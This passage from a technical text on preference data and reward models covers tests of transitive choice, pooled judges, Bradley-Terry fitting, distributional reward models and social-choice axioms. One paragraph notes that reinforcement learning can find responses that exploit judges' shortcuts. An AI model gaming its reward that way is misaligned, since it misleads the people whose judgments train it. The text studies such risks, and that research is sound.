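The p-value depends on the best-fitting mixture of consistent orders, which comes close to the data. The Bayes factor averages over all the mixtures, most of which fit this student's choices badly. Regenwetter and colleagues require "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt" before giving up transitivity, so with a p-value of 0.34 they keep it. A Bayesian who starts out considering the two models equally likely will conclude that Participant 1's choices probably weren't a mixture of consistent orders.

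### Birnbaum's objection

All these analyses use only the proportion of times that one option beat another. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objects that these proportions can't show whether preferences are transitive. A person whose preferences are always circular can still satisfy the triangle inequality if the cycle sometimes reverses direction. Table 1 could come from any of the four people below. The last two columns assume that each session presents each of the three pairs more than once.

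**Table 7: four ways for one person to produce Table 1**

| What the person does | Three choices, one per pair, form a cycle | Same answer when a pair is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of three consistent orders at random and keeps it for the session | 0% | 100% |
| Picks one of the same orders anew for every choice | 33% | 56% |
| Always has a circular preference, which runs the other way in a third of sessions | 100% | 100% |
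| Always has the same circular preference but makes a mistake in a third of choices | 33% | 56% |

We can distinguish the first and third people from each other and from the rest by repeating pairs within a session. The second and fourth people behave identically in this test, so more choices of this kind would not help us tell them apart.

Regenwetter and colleagues assume that every choice is independent of the others, as for the second person. They give a practical reason in a companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010). Ten pairs allow 1,024 patterns of answers, far too many to estimate the probability of each from 20 repetitions. If the choices are independent, ten probabilities describe them. Birnbaum checked the assumption against their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 participants, two rounds of choices tended to be less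 alike the further apart they were. This would be very unlikely (p = 0.004) if the choices were independent and tastes stayed the same.

Birnbaum prefers a *true-and-error model*. Each person has fixed preferences within a session, which may or may not be transitive, and makes a mistake on a given pair with probability e. If the pair appears twice in a session, the two answers differ with probability

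2e(1 − e)

If 18% of repeated answers differ, the error rate is 10%. This calculation doesn't assume that preferences are transitive, so a researcher can estimate the error rate first and then test for cycles.

Errors can also make a consistent person's choices violate the triangle inequality. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) describes someone who always prefers A to B to C but chooses wrongly 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. The resulting win probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70% match those of the second advisor, whose rationality Regenwetter and colleagues had questioned.

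A cycle among the three majorities is harder to explain as a mixture of consistent orders plus mistakes when the total in the triangle inequality is also above 2. Suppose people make mistakes less than half the time, and equally often whichever option they prefer. Mistakes then pull every win probability toward 50%, which can only lower the total when all three probabilities are above 50%. A mixture of consistent orders has a total of at most 2 before any mistakes, so mistakes can't raise it above 2 in this case.

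Participant 3's choices among a, c and e have this combination, with a total of 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 2.25. The standard error is about 0.17, so this triple alone is weak evidence, but testing all the triples together gave a p-value of 0.01 (Table 6).

In 2011 Birnbaum agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that there was very little evidence for the cycles Tversky had reported. The 2021 experiment found more evidence of cycles, using lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna had designed on a different principle. In one set, each lottery has three equally likely prizes, in pounds: X pays 15, 15 or 3, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more in each pair will therefore form a cycle by choosing X over Y, Y over Z,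 and Z over X.

Twenty-two people judged each pair 60 times over 30 sessions. Birnbaum's method found evidence for both explanations. According to the true-and-error model, seven people had significantly intransitive (circular) preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their preferences during the study.

### Comparing models on five datasets

Ranyard and colleagues returned to Tversky's lotteries with a simplified additive difference model:

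log-odds of choosing the larger prize = a₀ + a₁ × (number of steps between the lotteries)

For Participant 3, the best fit for the log-odds of choosing the larger prize is 2.94 − 1.00 × steps. The predicted chance of choosing it falls from about 87% for neighboring lotteries to 26% for a and e.

If a₀ is zero, this model is Bradley-Terry with evenly spaced scores. Around a loop of any three lotteries, the a₁ terms cancel and the cycle sum is a₀, so a₀ measures how far the person departs from any set of scores. For Participant 3 it is 2.94, compared with about 2.2 for Table 2.

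The researchers compared this model with a probabilistic version of the threshold rule, several transitive models, and a model that allows any win probabilities. They had usable data from 90 people across Tversky's study and four replications. For 41 of these people, the model with the most Bayesian support predicted a majority cycle, and for 26 of the 41 it also violated the triangle inequality. The threshold rule clearly explained the choices better for only four of the 41, which suggests that most of them were weighing both attributes instead of ignoring one.

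Pretests had selected 13 of the 90 people for their tendency toward cycles, and 10 of those 13 were among the 41. In the three studies without such selection, 31 of the 77 people (40%) were also among the 41, so selection does not explain the result. The rate varied widely among those studies, from 4 of 18 people in the study by Regenwetter and colleagues to 16 of 30 in another.

The cycles were also fairly predictable. In four of the studies, the researchers used one set of a person's choices to predict whether a separate set would contain a majority cycle. The Bayesian analysis supported an intransitive model for 20 of the 29 people predicted to have a cycle, but for only 5 of the 31 predicted not to. If the cycles were due to sampling error, the predictions should not have worked this well.

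The comparison does favor the intransitive model in one respect. Bayes factors favor narrow predictions that are correct, and this model has two parameters tailored to five evenly spaced lotteries. The two general conditions, weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, allow a wide range of win probabilities, which lowers their Bayes factors. For the 15 people whose best model satisfied the triangle inequality, a mixture of consistent orders could produce the same probabilities, so the 26 people whose best model broke both conditions are better evidence for circular preferences. Ranyard and colleagues didn't, however, test a model that adds mistakes to such a mixture.

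### What carries over to judging text

These rates are weak evidence of how often a reader's preferences among responses are circular. Tversky designed the lotteries to produce cycles, and fewer students met the pretest criterion when he changed them slightly. In a single-session test, 13 of 36 students met it with the original lotteries, 6 when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he made the steps in the prize smaller. Tversky thought that shortcuts like the threshold rule usually work well because "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". They may work less well in reinforcement learning, which searches for responses that judges prefer and can find ones that exploit their shortcuts.

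Tversky's second experiment is closer to judging responses. Students chose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and gave them profiles spaced to suit their own thresholds. On average, 31% of each student's sets of three applicants were circular, compared with 20% expected under weak stochastic transitivity. However, the students judged each pair only three times, too few for Regenwetter and colleagues to reanalyze. The applicants were also described by three numbers on a chart, while readers of a response have to decide for themselves what to compare.

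How a form presents responses may affect how readers compare them. Tversky suggested that people tend to evaluate options as wholes when they see them one at a time, but compare differences when they see the information one attribute at a time. If so, a form that asks about attributes in turn, such as which response is more accurate and then which is clearer, would encourage the kind of comparison that can produce cycles.

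Even readers with perfectly consistent preferences can produce judgments that Bradley-Terry does not fit. In the study of memory-aware reward models, people who judged the same pairs again changed 32% of their choices. If every change was due to a mistake, the error rate was 20%. Suppose readers always prefer A to B to C and make mistakes at this rate on every pair. They will choose the better response 80% of the time, even between A and C, where Bradley-Terry predicts 94%. If they judge each pair once, their choices will be circular in 16% of sets of three.

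The remedy therefore depends on the cause. If the misfit comes from mistakes, developers can keep one score per response and add an error rate to the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did. If a reader's preferences depend on circumstances, like those of the advisor with three classrooms, developers can include the circumstances in the prompt so that each situation gets its own scores. Neither change helps if the reader's preferences are circular at a given moment.

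To tell these causes apart, researchers would need the same reader to compare every pair from a set of at least three responses to one prompt, twice per session, over many sessions. This is harder with text than with lotteries, because readers are more likely to remember an essay, and their earlier verdict on it, than a prize of $4.75.

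## Pooling judges who disagree

Preference data usually come from many people. Even if each person has a fixed, consistent order of preference, their pooled judgments can form a table that no scores fit. Tables 1 and 2 can both arise this way.

### The judges behind Tables 1 and 2

The advisor with three classrooms produced Table 1 by following a different consistent order each day. Three equal groups of judges produce the same table if one group ranks the responses A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. This is the Condorcet paradox, a standard example in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

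Table 2 needs groups of unequal size.

**Table 8: three groups of judges who produce Table 2**

| Order | Share of judges | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | yes | yes | yes |
| B, C, A | 30% | no | no | yes |
| C, B, A | 10% | no | no | no |
| **Win probability** | | **60%** | **60%** | **90%** |

Most of these judges rank A first, but the fitted scores rank B first because 40% of the judges rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that ranking by average win rate favors the response acceptable to the most people over one with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that this rule favors bland responses over distinctive ones.

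We can't tell from the table which groups produced it. A population of judges split among the orders in the proportions described earlier for a single person (50% A, B, C; 30% B, C, A; 10% B, A, C; 10% C, A, B) gives the same win probabilities, and only half of those judges put A first.

### Mixing judges who each follow Bradley-Terry

The judges in Table 8 never waver, but the problem doesn't depend on that. Suppose each judge i has private scores and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The pooled win probability is then

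P(A beats B) = average over judges of 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)))

Pooling judges averages their probabilities, which generally breaks the Bradley-Terry rule that the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. For example, suppose half the judges choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 94% of the time, which fits Bradley-Terry, while the other half find all three responses equally good. Together they choose A over B and B over C 65% of the time each. Bradley-Terry scores that match those two rates would predict 78% for A over C, but the pooled judges choose A over C 72% of the time.

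Judges who don't always follow their own ranking can also produce a majority cycle. If the three groups behind Table 1 each choose the higher of two adjacent responses in their ranking 80% of the time, and their first choice over their last 94% of the time, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 55%. Mixtures follow Bradley-Terry in special cases, such as when there are only two responses or when all judges have the same score gaps.

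### Hidden context and average utility

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the judge's identity, the day of the week, a momentary lapse, and the instructions the judge was following.

Fitting one set of scores averages over the hidden context, and with balanced data the scores rank responses by average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare this with ranking by *average utility*, the benefit of a response averaged over contexts. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from reading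 about the grant and the other 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. But responses that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

The two rankings agree if hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for the case in which deviations from average utility are independent and identically distributed across responses (with a mild condition on the distribution's shape). The grant example violates the assumption of identical distributions because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about other advice.

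Average win rate can also rank options differently from average utility even when every majority agrees with average utility. Suppose each judge in Table 8 gets 2 units of utility from a first choice, 1 from a second and 0 from a third. The averages are then 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C, the same as the win totals, so B comes first on both measures. Now suppose the 60% who prefer A get 3 units from it instead of 2. A's average rises to 1.8, and average utility ranks the options A, B, C, as the majorities do. But nobody's choices have changed, so the fitted scores still put B first.

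No other way of fitting the same comparisons could solve this, since the data are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. The average win rate instead measures each response's percentile among all responses in a given context, averaged over contexts. A percentile can't exceed 100 however much someone needs a response, so the fit underweights intense preferences. That hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views.

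Halpern and colleagues report a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues on how much utility can be lost. It assumes that each judge's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the log-odds of a judge's choice equal η times the difference in utility. Training on the fitted scores without a KL penalty produces a policy that always writes the response with the highest average win rate. When η is large, the best response has, in the worst case, at least about η times the average utility of the one the policy writes. No method that sees only one anonymous comparison per judge can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Typical losses could be much smaller than these worst cases.

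Judges may also gain by misreporting their preferences. In Table 8, supporters of A who choose C over B would lower B's average win rate without affecting A's. If slightly more than one in six of them did so, A would come first. This weakness of the Borda count has long been known in voting theory, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it carries over to reward learning.

### Giving each response a distribution

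Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the predicted win probability is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This restores something that Thurstone's Case V removed, since a response that divides opinion can have a wider spread than one that doesn't. In the other version, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced scores. Training uses the same winner-and-loser records as before.

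They first tested the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. An option above 0.8 had a utility of either twice its number or zero, with equal probability, so its average utility still equaled its number. The ordinary fit followed the average win rate, under which option 0.9 does no better than option 0.4. The distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

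The main experiment used HH-RLHF, in which some judges were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A model trained on both kinds of comparison isn't given the instruction behind each one. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

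**Table 9: ordinary and distributional reward models on HH-RLHF**

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
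| List of scores | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, 1st percentile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Replacing scores with distributions did not help by itself, as both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their distributions, which penalizes an answer that does very badly in some contexts. With this ranking, helpfulness accuracy was about two points lower than the ordinary model's. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these reward models, so the results don't show how often such a chatbot would give harmful answers.

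The distributions also help detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate r², the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the model with a list of scores, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both models r² is clearly lower on the combined data, but its absolute value means little, because 0.53 came from data with mixed instructions for one model and from data with a single instruction for the other.

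Giving each response a distribution of scores still can't represent every pooled table. In the mean-and-variance version, the response with the higher mean always wins the majority, so a cycle is impossible. A list of scores can produce cycles, as nontransitive dice do, but with three independent distributions, the majorities in a cycle can't all exceed about 62%, so this version can't represent Table 1. Both versions draw the scores of two responses independently, but in reality the same judge compares both responses, and that judge's tastes affect both scores.

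### Fairness axioms

Social choice theorists evaluate voting rules by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward learning. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every judge prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of responses form a consistent ranking, the scores follow it.

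Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality when every response has its own free score and each judge has a consistent order and compares every pair. If every judge prefers A to B, then A beats any third response at least as often as B does, so A has the higher average win rate and therefore the higher score. But the fit violates majority consistency, as Table 2 shows.

Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms fail when the score must be a weighted sum of a response's features, as in the final layer of a reward model. Their theorem covers the logistic loss and nearly every other convex loss in use. A small example modeled on their proof has four responses with two features each. Two judges weight the features 1 and 2, and a third weights them −1 and 0.

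**Table 10: a unanimous preference that the fit reverses**

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to two judges | Value to the third judge | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.53 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All three judges prefer S to R, but the fitted weights, 0.33 and 0.20, give S the lower score. The other five pairs, on which the judges disagree, almost entirely determine the weights because their features differ much more. Scoring S above R would reduce the loss on that pair only slightly, since R and S have nearly the same features.

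A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that both axioms can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and suitably bounded weights. The paper's voters can be written principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, instead of people. Unanimity is more likely among a few principles than among many judges, so failures to respect it are more relevant in that setting.

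These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common or large. As in Table 10, the reversed pair is two responses that the model can barely distinguish. The counterexamples also use more responses for more flexible models. The one for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. On a fixed set of responses, a flexible enough model could give each response its own score and would then respect unanimity.

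Hollender and Kraiczy also look for data that would restore Pareto optimality when scores are weighted sums of features. Each comparison has a direction and a length in feature space, given by the difference between the two responses' features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the fitted scores respect every unanimous preference, including preferences about responses outside the data. Pareto optimality can still fail when the directions are even but the lengths vary. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling the feature differences in the loss. To even out the directions, they may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much data this would take.

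Majority consistency fails even with these ideal data. Dong and colleagues attribute a broader result to the paper, that reweighting can make the scores follow the majorities. Giving extra weight to comparisons of A with B does this in Table 2, but that example doesn't show that reweighting works in general. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. If 51% of judges share one set of weights and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the model to adopt the larger group's weights completely, and to switch to the other set if 2% of the judges change sides.

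Other researchers change the objective. Ge and colleagues propose a rule based on the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats by majority. Their version satisfies both axioms because it imposes unanimous preferences as constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming to find suitable scores and gives a second program that also ranks any Condorcet winner first.

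*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) keeps gradient training but uses losses that level off, penalizing a very wrong prediction only slightly more than a moderately wrong one. One of these losses approximates the number of judgments that a ranking contradicts, and the ranking with the fewest contradictions in Table 2 is A, B, C. Another is meant to imitate the Copeland rule, but the proof that it follows majorities covers one pair at a time. With several responses, larger majorities still count for more in this loss, unlike in the Copeland rule.

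Reward learning can also violate the axiom that adding paraphrases of an existing answer to a set shouldn't change how the other answers rank, because average win rates depend on which opponents are present. If the set in Table 2 also contained two paraphrases of B, each winning half its comparisons with B and with the other paraphrase, A would still win 60% of its comparisons, but B's average would fall from 65% to 57.5%, and A would come first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, though developers then have to choose how to measure similarity.

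### Two theories about majorities

Two papers with overlapping authors seem to disagree about how much this matters. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that reward models almost certainly can't represent human preferences when there are many responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward learning respects majorities under realistic conditions.

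Liu and colleagues assume a panel of at least three judges, each with a strict ranking of all n responses. In their model, a judge fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to that response's fixed weight. They prove that the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast in some power of n. A Condorcet winner also becomes rare. With three judges and bounded weights, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

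In the theorem, preferences count as representable if some set of scores puts the majority's choice higher in every pair. This is a weaker requirement than fitting Bradley-Terry, and the preferences in Table 2 meet it. The theorem concerns large n. With three judges, three responses and all rankings equally likely, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a majority cycle.

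The cycles in this theorem come from having a small panel. If all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair, and equal scores describe it perfectly. With unequal weights, the population's probability of preferring A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model could therefore represent the population without loss, even though the majorities of almost every panel contain a cycle. The theorem shows that a fixed panel's majorities are unreliable in a large set, not that the underlying preferences are circular.

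Xiao and colleagues use a different dataset, in which exactly one judge compares each pair. Every recorded win probability is then 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate depends only on how many rivals it beat. A response that beat all its rivals therefore ranks first. If the recorded results form a complete order, the scores follow it. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite. If three responses form a cycle, the theorem guarantees nothing about their order.

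The two theorems are compatible, because Liu and colleagues calculate how likely a cycle is, while Xiao and colleagues describe what the fit does when there isn't one. But each majority that Xiao and colleagues prove the fit respects is a single judge's vote. If we choose a judge at random from Table 8 for each pair, the recorded results put A first 36% of the time, B first 36% and C first 4%, and form a cycle the other 24%. Scores that follow these records perfectly would miss the population's majority winner in most cases. A network trained on many similar sets would average their labels and move back toward ranking by average win rate.

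Xiao and colleagues suggest collecting several labels for each pair and training only on the majority verdict. This implements the Copeland rule, which satisfies both axioms when every response has a free score and every judge ranks the responses consistently. It would put A first in Table 2. The method needs enough labels per pair to find the true majority. With three judges per pair, the majority would favor A over B only 65% of the time. The method also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, so the score gaps no longer show how much people disagree.

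### Pooled, separate or distributional rewards

A single pooled reward needs the least data, because developers don't have to know who made each comparison. It works well if the judges share a standard and disagree mainly because of mistakes. If they differ in taste, the makeup of the panel partly decides which response wins. A panel with equal numbers of high- and low-income students would split evenly over the Pell Grant information. Recruiting more judges from the same customers would not change the original result. To reweight the panel, developers need background information about the judges.

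Each group in Table 8 has a consistent order, so a separate reward for each group could represent the preferences that pooling loses. To learn these rewards, developers need an identifier for each judge and more than one comparison from each. With only one, they can't tell whether judges disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per judge are enough in theory to recover the distribution of tastes, under certain assumptions about its structure. In practice, developers will need more because real data contain mistakes.

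For data without judge codes, Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the pooled win probabilities. The models in the set may not correspond to real groups, because at least two different populations produce Table 2. Developers can also express an individual user's reward as a weighted combination of shared rewards and estimate the weights from a few of that user's comparisons. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalization can reinforce a user's existing views.

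Developers also have to decide how to use separate rewards when they don't know who is asking. Xiao and colleagues propose that a policy should produce each response in proportion to the share of people who favor it. For Table 8, that means producing A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The optimal policy calculated earlier from the pooled scores, with β = 1, produces them 40%, 46% and 14% of the time. Developers can't calculate the target percentages from pooled win probabilities, because for the other population that produces Table 2 the targets would be 50%, 40% and 10%. They also need to know people's first choices.

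A model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response can be trained without codes identifying the judges or repeated labels, but disagreement has to be predictable from the text. The model can be used to flag contentious responses in an existing dataset, but not to identify who objects to them.

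## Putting several qualities on one scale

Even a judge with stable tastes weighs several qualities at once. One response may be accurate but curt and another friendly but wrong, and a reward model gives each a single score. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure handwriting and school ability, so their work is a good guide to what such a score measures.

### What Thurstone's simplest case leaves out

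Case V, the close relative of Bradley-Terry, assumes that impressions of every specimen vary by the same amount. Thurstone derived it from a more general law, which *Three Psychophysical Laws* gives without approximations:

S(A) − S(B) = x × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r σ(A)σ(B))

S is the typical impression a specimen makes, and σ is the spread of impressions around it. The win probability determines x, which is 0 for an even contest and 1.28 for a 90% win rate. The correlation r measures how much impressions of the two specimens rise and fall together within a judgment.

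Suppose A is typically 1 unit better than B and the correlation is zero. If both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A is ambiguous and has a spread of 2, it wins only 69% of the time. Case V treats the lower win rate as a smaller difference in quality. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* states that people notice equal differences equally often only when the spreads are equal.

The correlation r between a judge's ratings of the two specimens matters as much. Thurstone thought that a judge in a generous mood would rate both higher, making r positive, while contrast between them would make it negative. If both spreads are 1, a specimen that leads by 1 unit wins 76% of comparisons when r is 0, 94% when r is 0.8, and 72% when r is −0.5.

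A judge who weighs several qualities can produce both effects. Suppose the weight the judge gives to tone changes from day to day. The scores of responses with a notably good or bad tone then vary widely, and the scores of two responses with a similar tone rise and fall together. The judge compares those two more consistently than two responses that differ in tone, even if the typical gap in scores is the same.

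Estimating all this takes more data than most preference datasets contain. With a separate correlation for every pair, there are always more unknowns than win probabilities. With one shared correlation, n specimens have 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities, so the law needs at least five specimens. Case III sets the correlation to zero and needs four. Case IV also assumes that the spreads differ only moderately, and Thurstone expected it to be the most useful version. *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* later gave a criterion for choosing between Cases III and V. Datasets with two responses per prompt can be used to fit only Case V.

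In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, Thurstone also tested the assumption of zero correlation on rankings of 20 handwriting specimens by 370 people. From the share of people who gave each specimen each rank, he predicted how often one specimen would rank above another if their ranks were independent. The predictions were off by only 0.0078 on average, but many of the 190 pairs were far apart in quality, where almost any assumed correlation gives an accurate prediction. The judges also ranked the specimens on excellence alone. When responses differ in several qualities, such as chattiness, judges who dislike one of them will rank all the responses that have it low together, and the ranks will not be independent.

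Even the full law can't reproduce every preference table. In Table 2, x is 0.25 for A over B and for A over C, and 1.28 for B over C. The difference in typical impression between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. This would require the spread for A and C to exceed the spread for A and B by about five times the spread for B and C, where each spread is that of the difference between the two impressions. Whatever the correlations, the excess can be no larger than the spread for B and C.

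### The reference composite

Educational testers often fit a single ability to a test that measures several. Their models belong to *item response theory*, which relates answers on test questions to latent traits and includes the Rasch model. With two abilities, a common version is

log-odds of a correct answer = a₁ × ability 1 + a₂ × ability 2 + d

where a₁ and a₂, the question's *discriminations*, show how strongly it depends on each ability, and d shows how easy it is.

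If a tester fits a one-ability model to such data, the estimated ability is approximately a weighted average of the two. *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement* (Liao, Bolt and Kim, 2024) traces this idea to a 1986 paper by Wang, who called the average the *reference composite*. Its weights depend on the questions' discriminations. If a mathematics test has many algebra questions with high discrimination and a few geometry questions with low discrimination, the "mathematical ability" it measures is mostly algebra. Different questions would measure a different blend in the same students.

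The weight of each quality can also change along the scale. Liao and colleagues simulated 10,000 people answering 20 questions on one ability and 20 on another, where the two abilities had a correlation of 0.7. When the two sets of questions were equally difficult, both abilities had a weight of about 0.49 across the whole scale. When the first set was much easier, the first ability had a weight of 0.62 in the lower half of the scale and 0.35 in the upper half, and the second ability's weights were nearly the reverse.

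They found the same pattern in a reading test taken by more than 75,000 young American children. The easiest questions required children to name letters, and the hardest required them to decode words or fill in blanks. The weight of letter knowledge fell from 0.44 in the lower half of the scale to 0.16 in the upper half, while the weight of decoding rose from 0.72 to 0.92.

Comparisons are to a reward model what questions are to a test. If bad responses are bad mostly because they're inaccurate, and good ones differ mostly in tone, the bottom of the scale may measure accuracy and the top may measure tone, even if nobody intended this. That would matter for training because a policy moves toward the top of the scale as it improves, and scores there would contain little information about accuracy.

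### A blend of accuracy and tone

Suppose two responses differ by one unit in accuracy and one unit in tone. If one response is better on both, judges choose it 90% of the time. If one is more accurate and the other has the better tone, judges choose the more accurate response 80% of the time when the facts are easy to check. When the facts are hard to check, judges rely on tone and choose the more accurate response only 20% of the time.

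A reward model scores each response as a weighted sum of accuracy and tone, and has no feature for how easy the facts are to check. The two weights must add up to ln 9, or 2.20, to reproduce the 90%. Their difference must equal the log-odds that the more accurate response wins a conflicting pair, and those log-odds depend on the mix of pairs. The last column of Table 11 shows the result of applying the weights to a new pair, in which response P is one unit more accurate than Q but 1.5 units worse in tone.

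**Table 11: the mix of pairs decides the blend**

| Pairs with easily checked facts | More accurate response wins a conflict | Weight of accuracy | Weight of tone | Score of P minus score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 0.72 | 1.48 | −1.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.55 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.48 | 0.72 | +0.39 |

Accuracy counts half as much as tone in the top row and twice as much in the bottom row, which reverses the ranking of P and Q even though no judge has changed their mind. A developer could cause such a shift without noticing by adding a batch of long technical prompts to the dataset.

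The mix of agreeing and conflicting pairs affects the weights when judges' trade-offs vary for a reason the score can't represent. If judges made the same trade-off in every pair, any dataset with both kinds of pairs would give the same weights.

### Why reliability does not reveal the blend

Some examiners grade essays by *comparative judgement*. They choose the better of two essays at a time, and fitting a Bradley-Terry or Rasch model turns the choices into marks. The usual check is for reliability, which means whether another set of judgments would put the essays in the same order.

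A blend of qualities can pass this check perfectly. Suppose examiners give equal weight to content and style, and the two are uncorrelated and vary equally among the essays. With enough comparisons, two panels will produce almost identical marks, but those marks will correlate only 0.71 with content. If content and style have a correlation of 0.6, the marks will correlate 0.89 with content, which makes them even easier to mistake for a measure of content. Splitting a preference dataset at random has the same weakness, because each half contains the same mix of pairs and so produces the same weights.

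A good overall fit is also weak evidence of a single quality. On the reading test, one component accounted for 79% of the variance. Many testers would accept that as evidence of a single ability, although there were clearly two. The manual for Revelle's Thurstone scaling software gives a more extreme example, in which a one-dimensional scale fits 100 random rankings almost perfectly. This happens because the fit statistic compares the squared errors with the squared proportions. Random rankings produce proportions near 50%, and equal scores predict exactly 50%, so the errors are tiny by comparison.

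To find out what a score measures, a researcher needs evidence beyond the overall verdicts. The researcher can have separate judges rate accuracy and tone on a sample, then check how the score relates to each. The researcher can also refit the model on a different mix of pairs and check whether the weights change.

### Differences that judges do not notice

The hard-to-check pairs in Table 11 are a case of limited attention, the subject of Xing's model. It adds two quantities to Bradley-Terry:

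log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × [R(A) − R(B)]

R is the *deliberative reward*, the value a judge would give a response after considering everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier β is how much attention the judge gives the difference in this pair. The default η is a pull toward one response regardless of merit, for example because of its position or confident style.

The form comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which a judge benefits from choosing well but loses a fixed amount of that benefit for each unit of information used. Under the judge's best strategy, the log-odds have the form above, with β equal to 1 divided by that fixed amount. The formula holds exactly only under special conditions, so Xing uses it as an approximation.

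If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, limited attention shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, and Bradley-Terry still fits. When β varies between pairs, the cycle sums are generally no longer zero, and the fitted scores can rank responses wrongly.

Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.08. The responses may be nearly equal, with a reward gap of 0.08 and full attention (β = 1). A may instead be better by 2, with little attention (β = 0.04). Or B may be better by 2, with full attention, but a default of 2.08 favors A. Xing calls a pair with a small gap "hard because close" and one with a large unnoticed gap "hard because hidden". The win probability is 52% in all three cases, so no number of additional labels for this pair would show which explanation is right.

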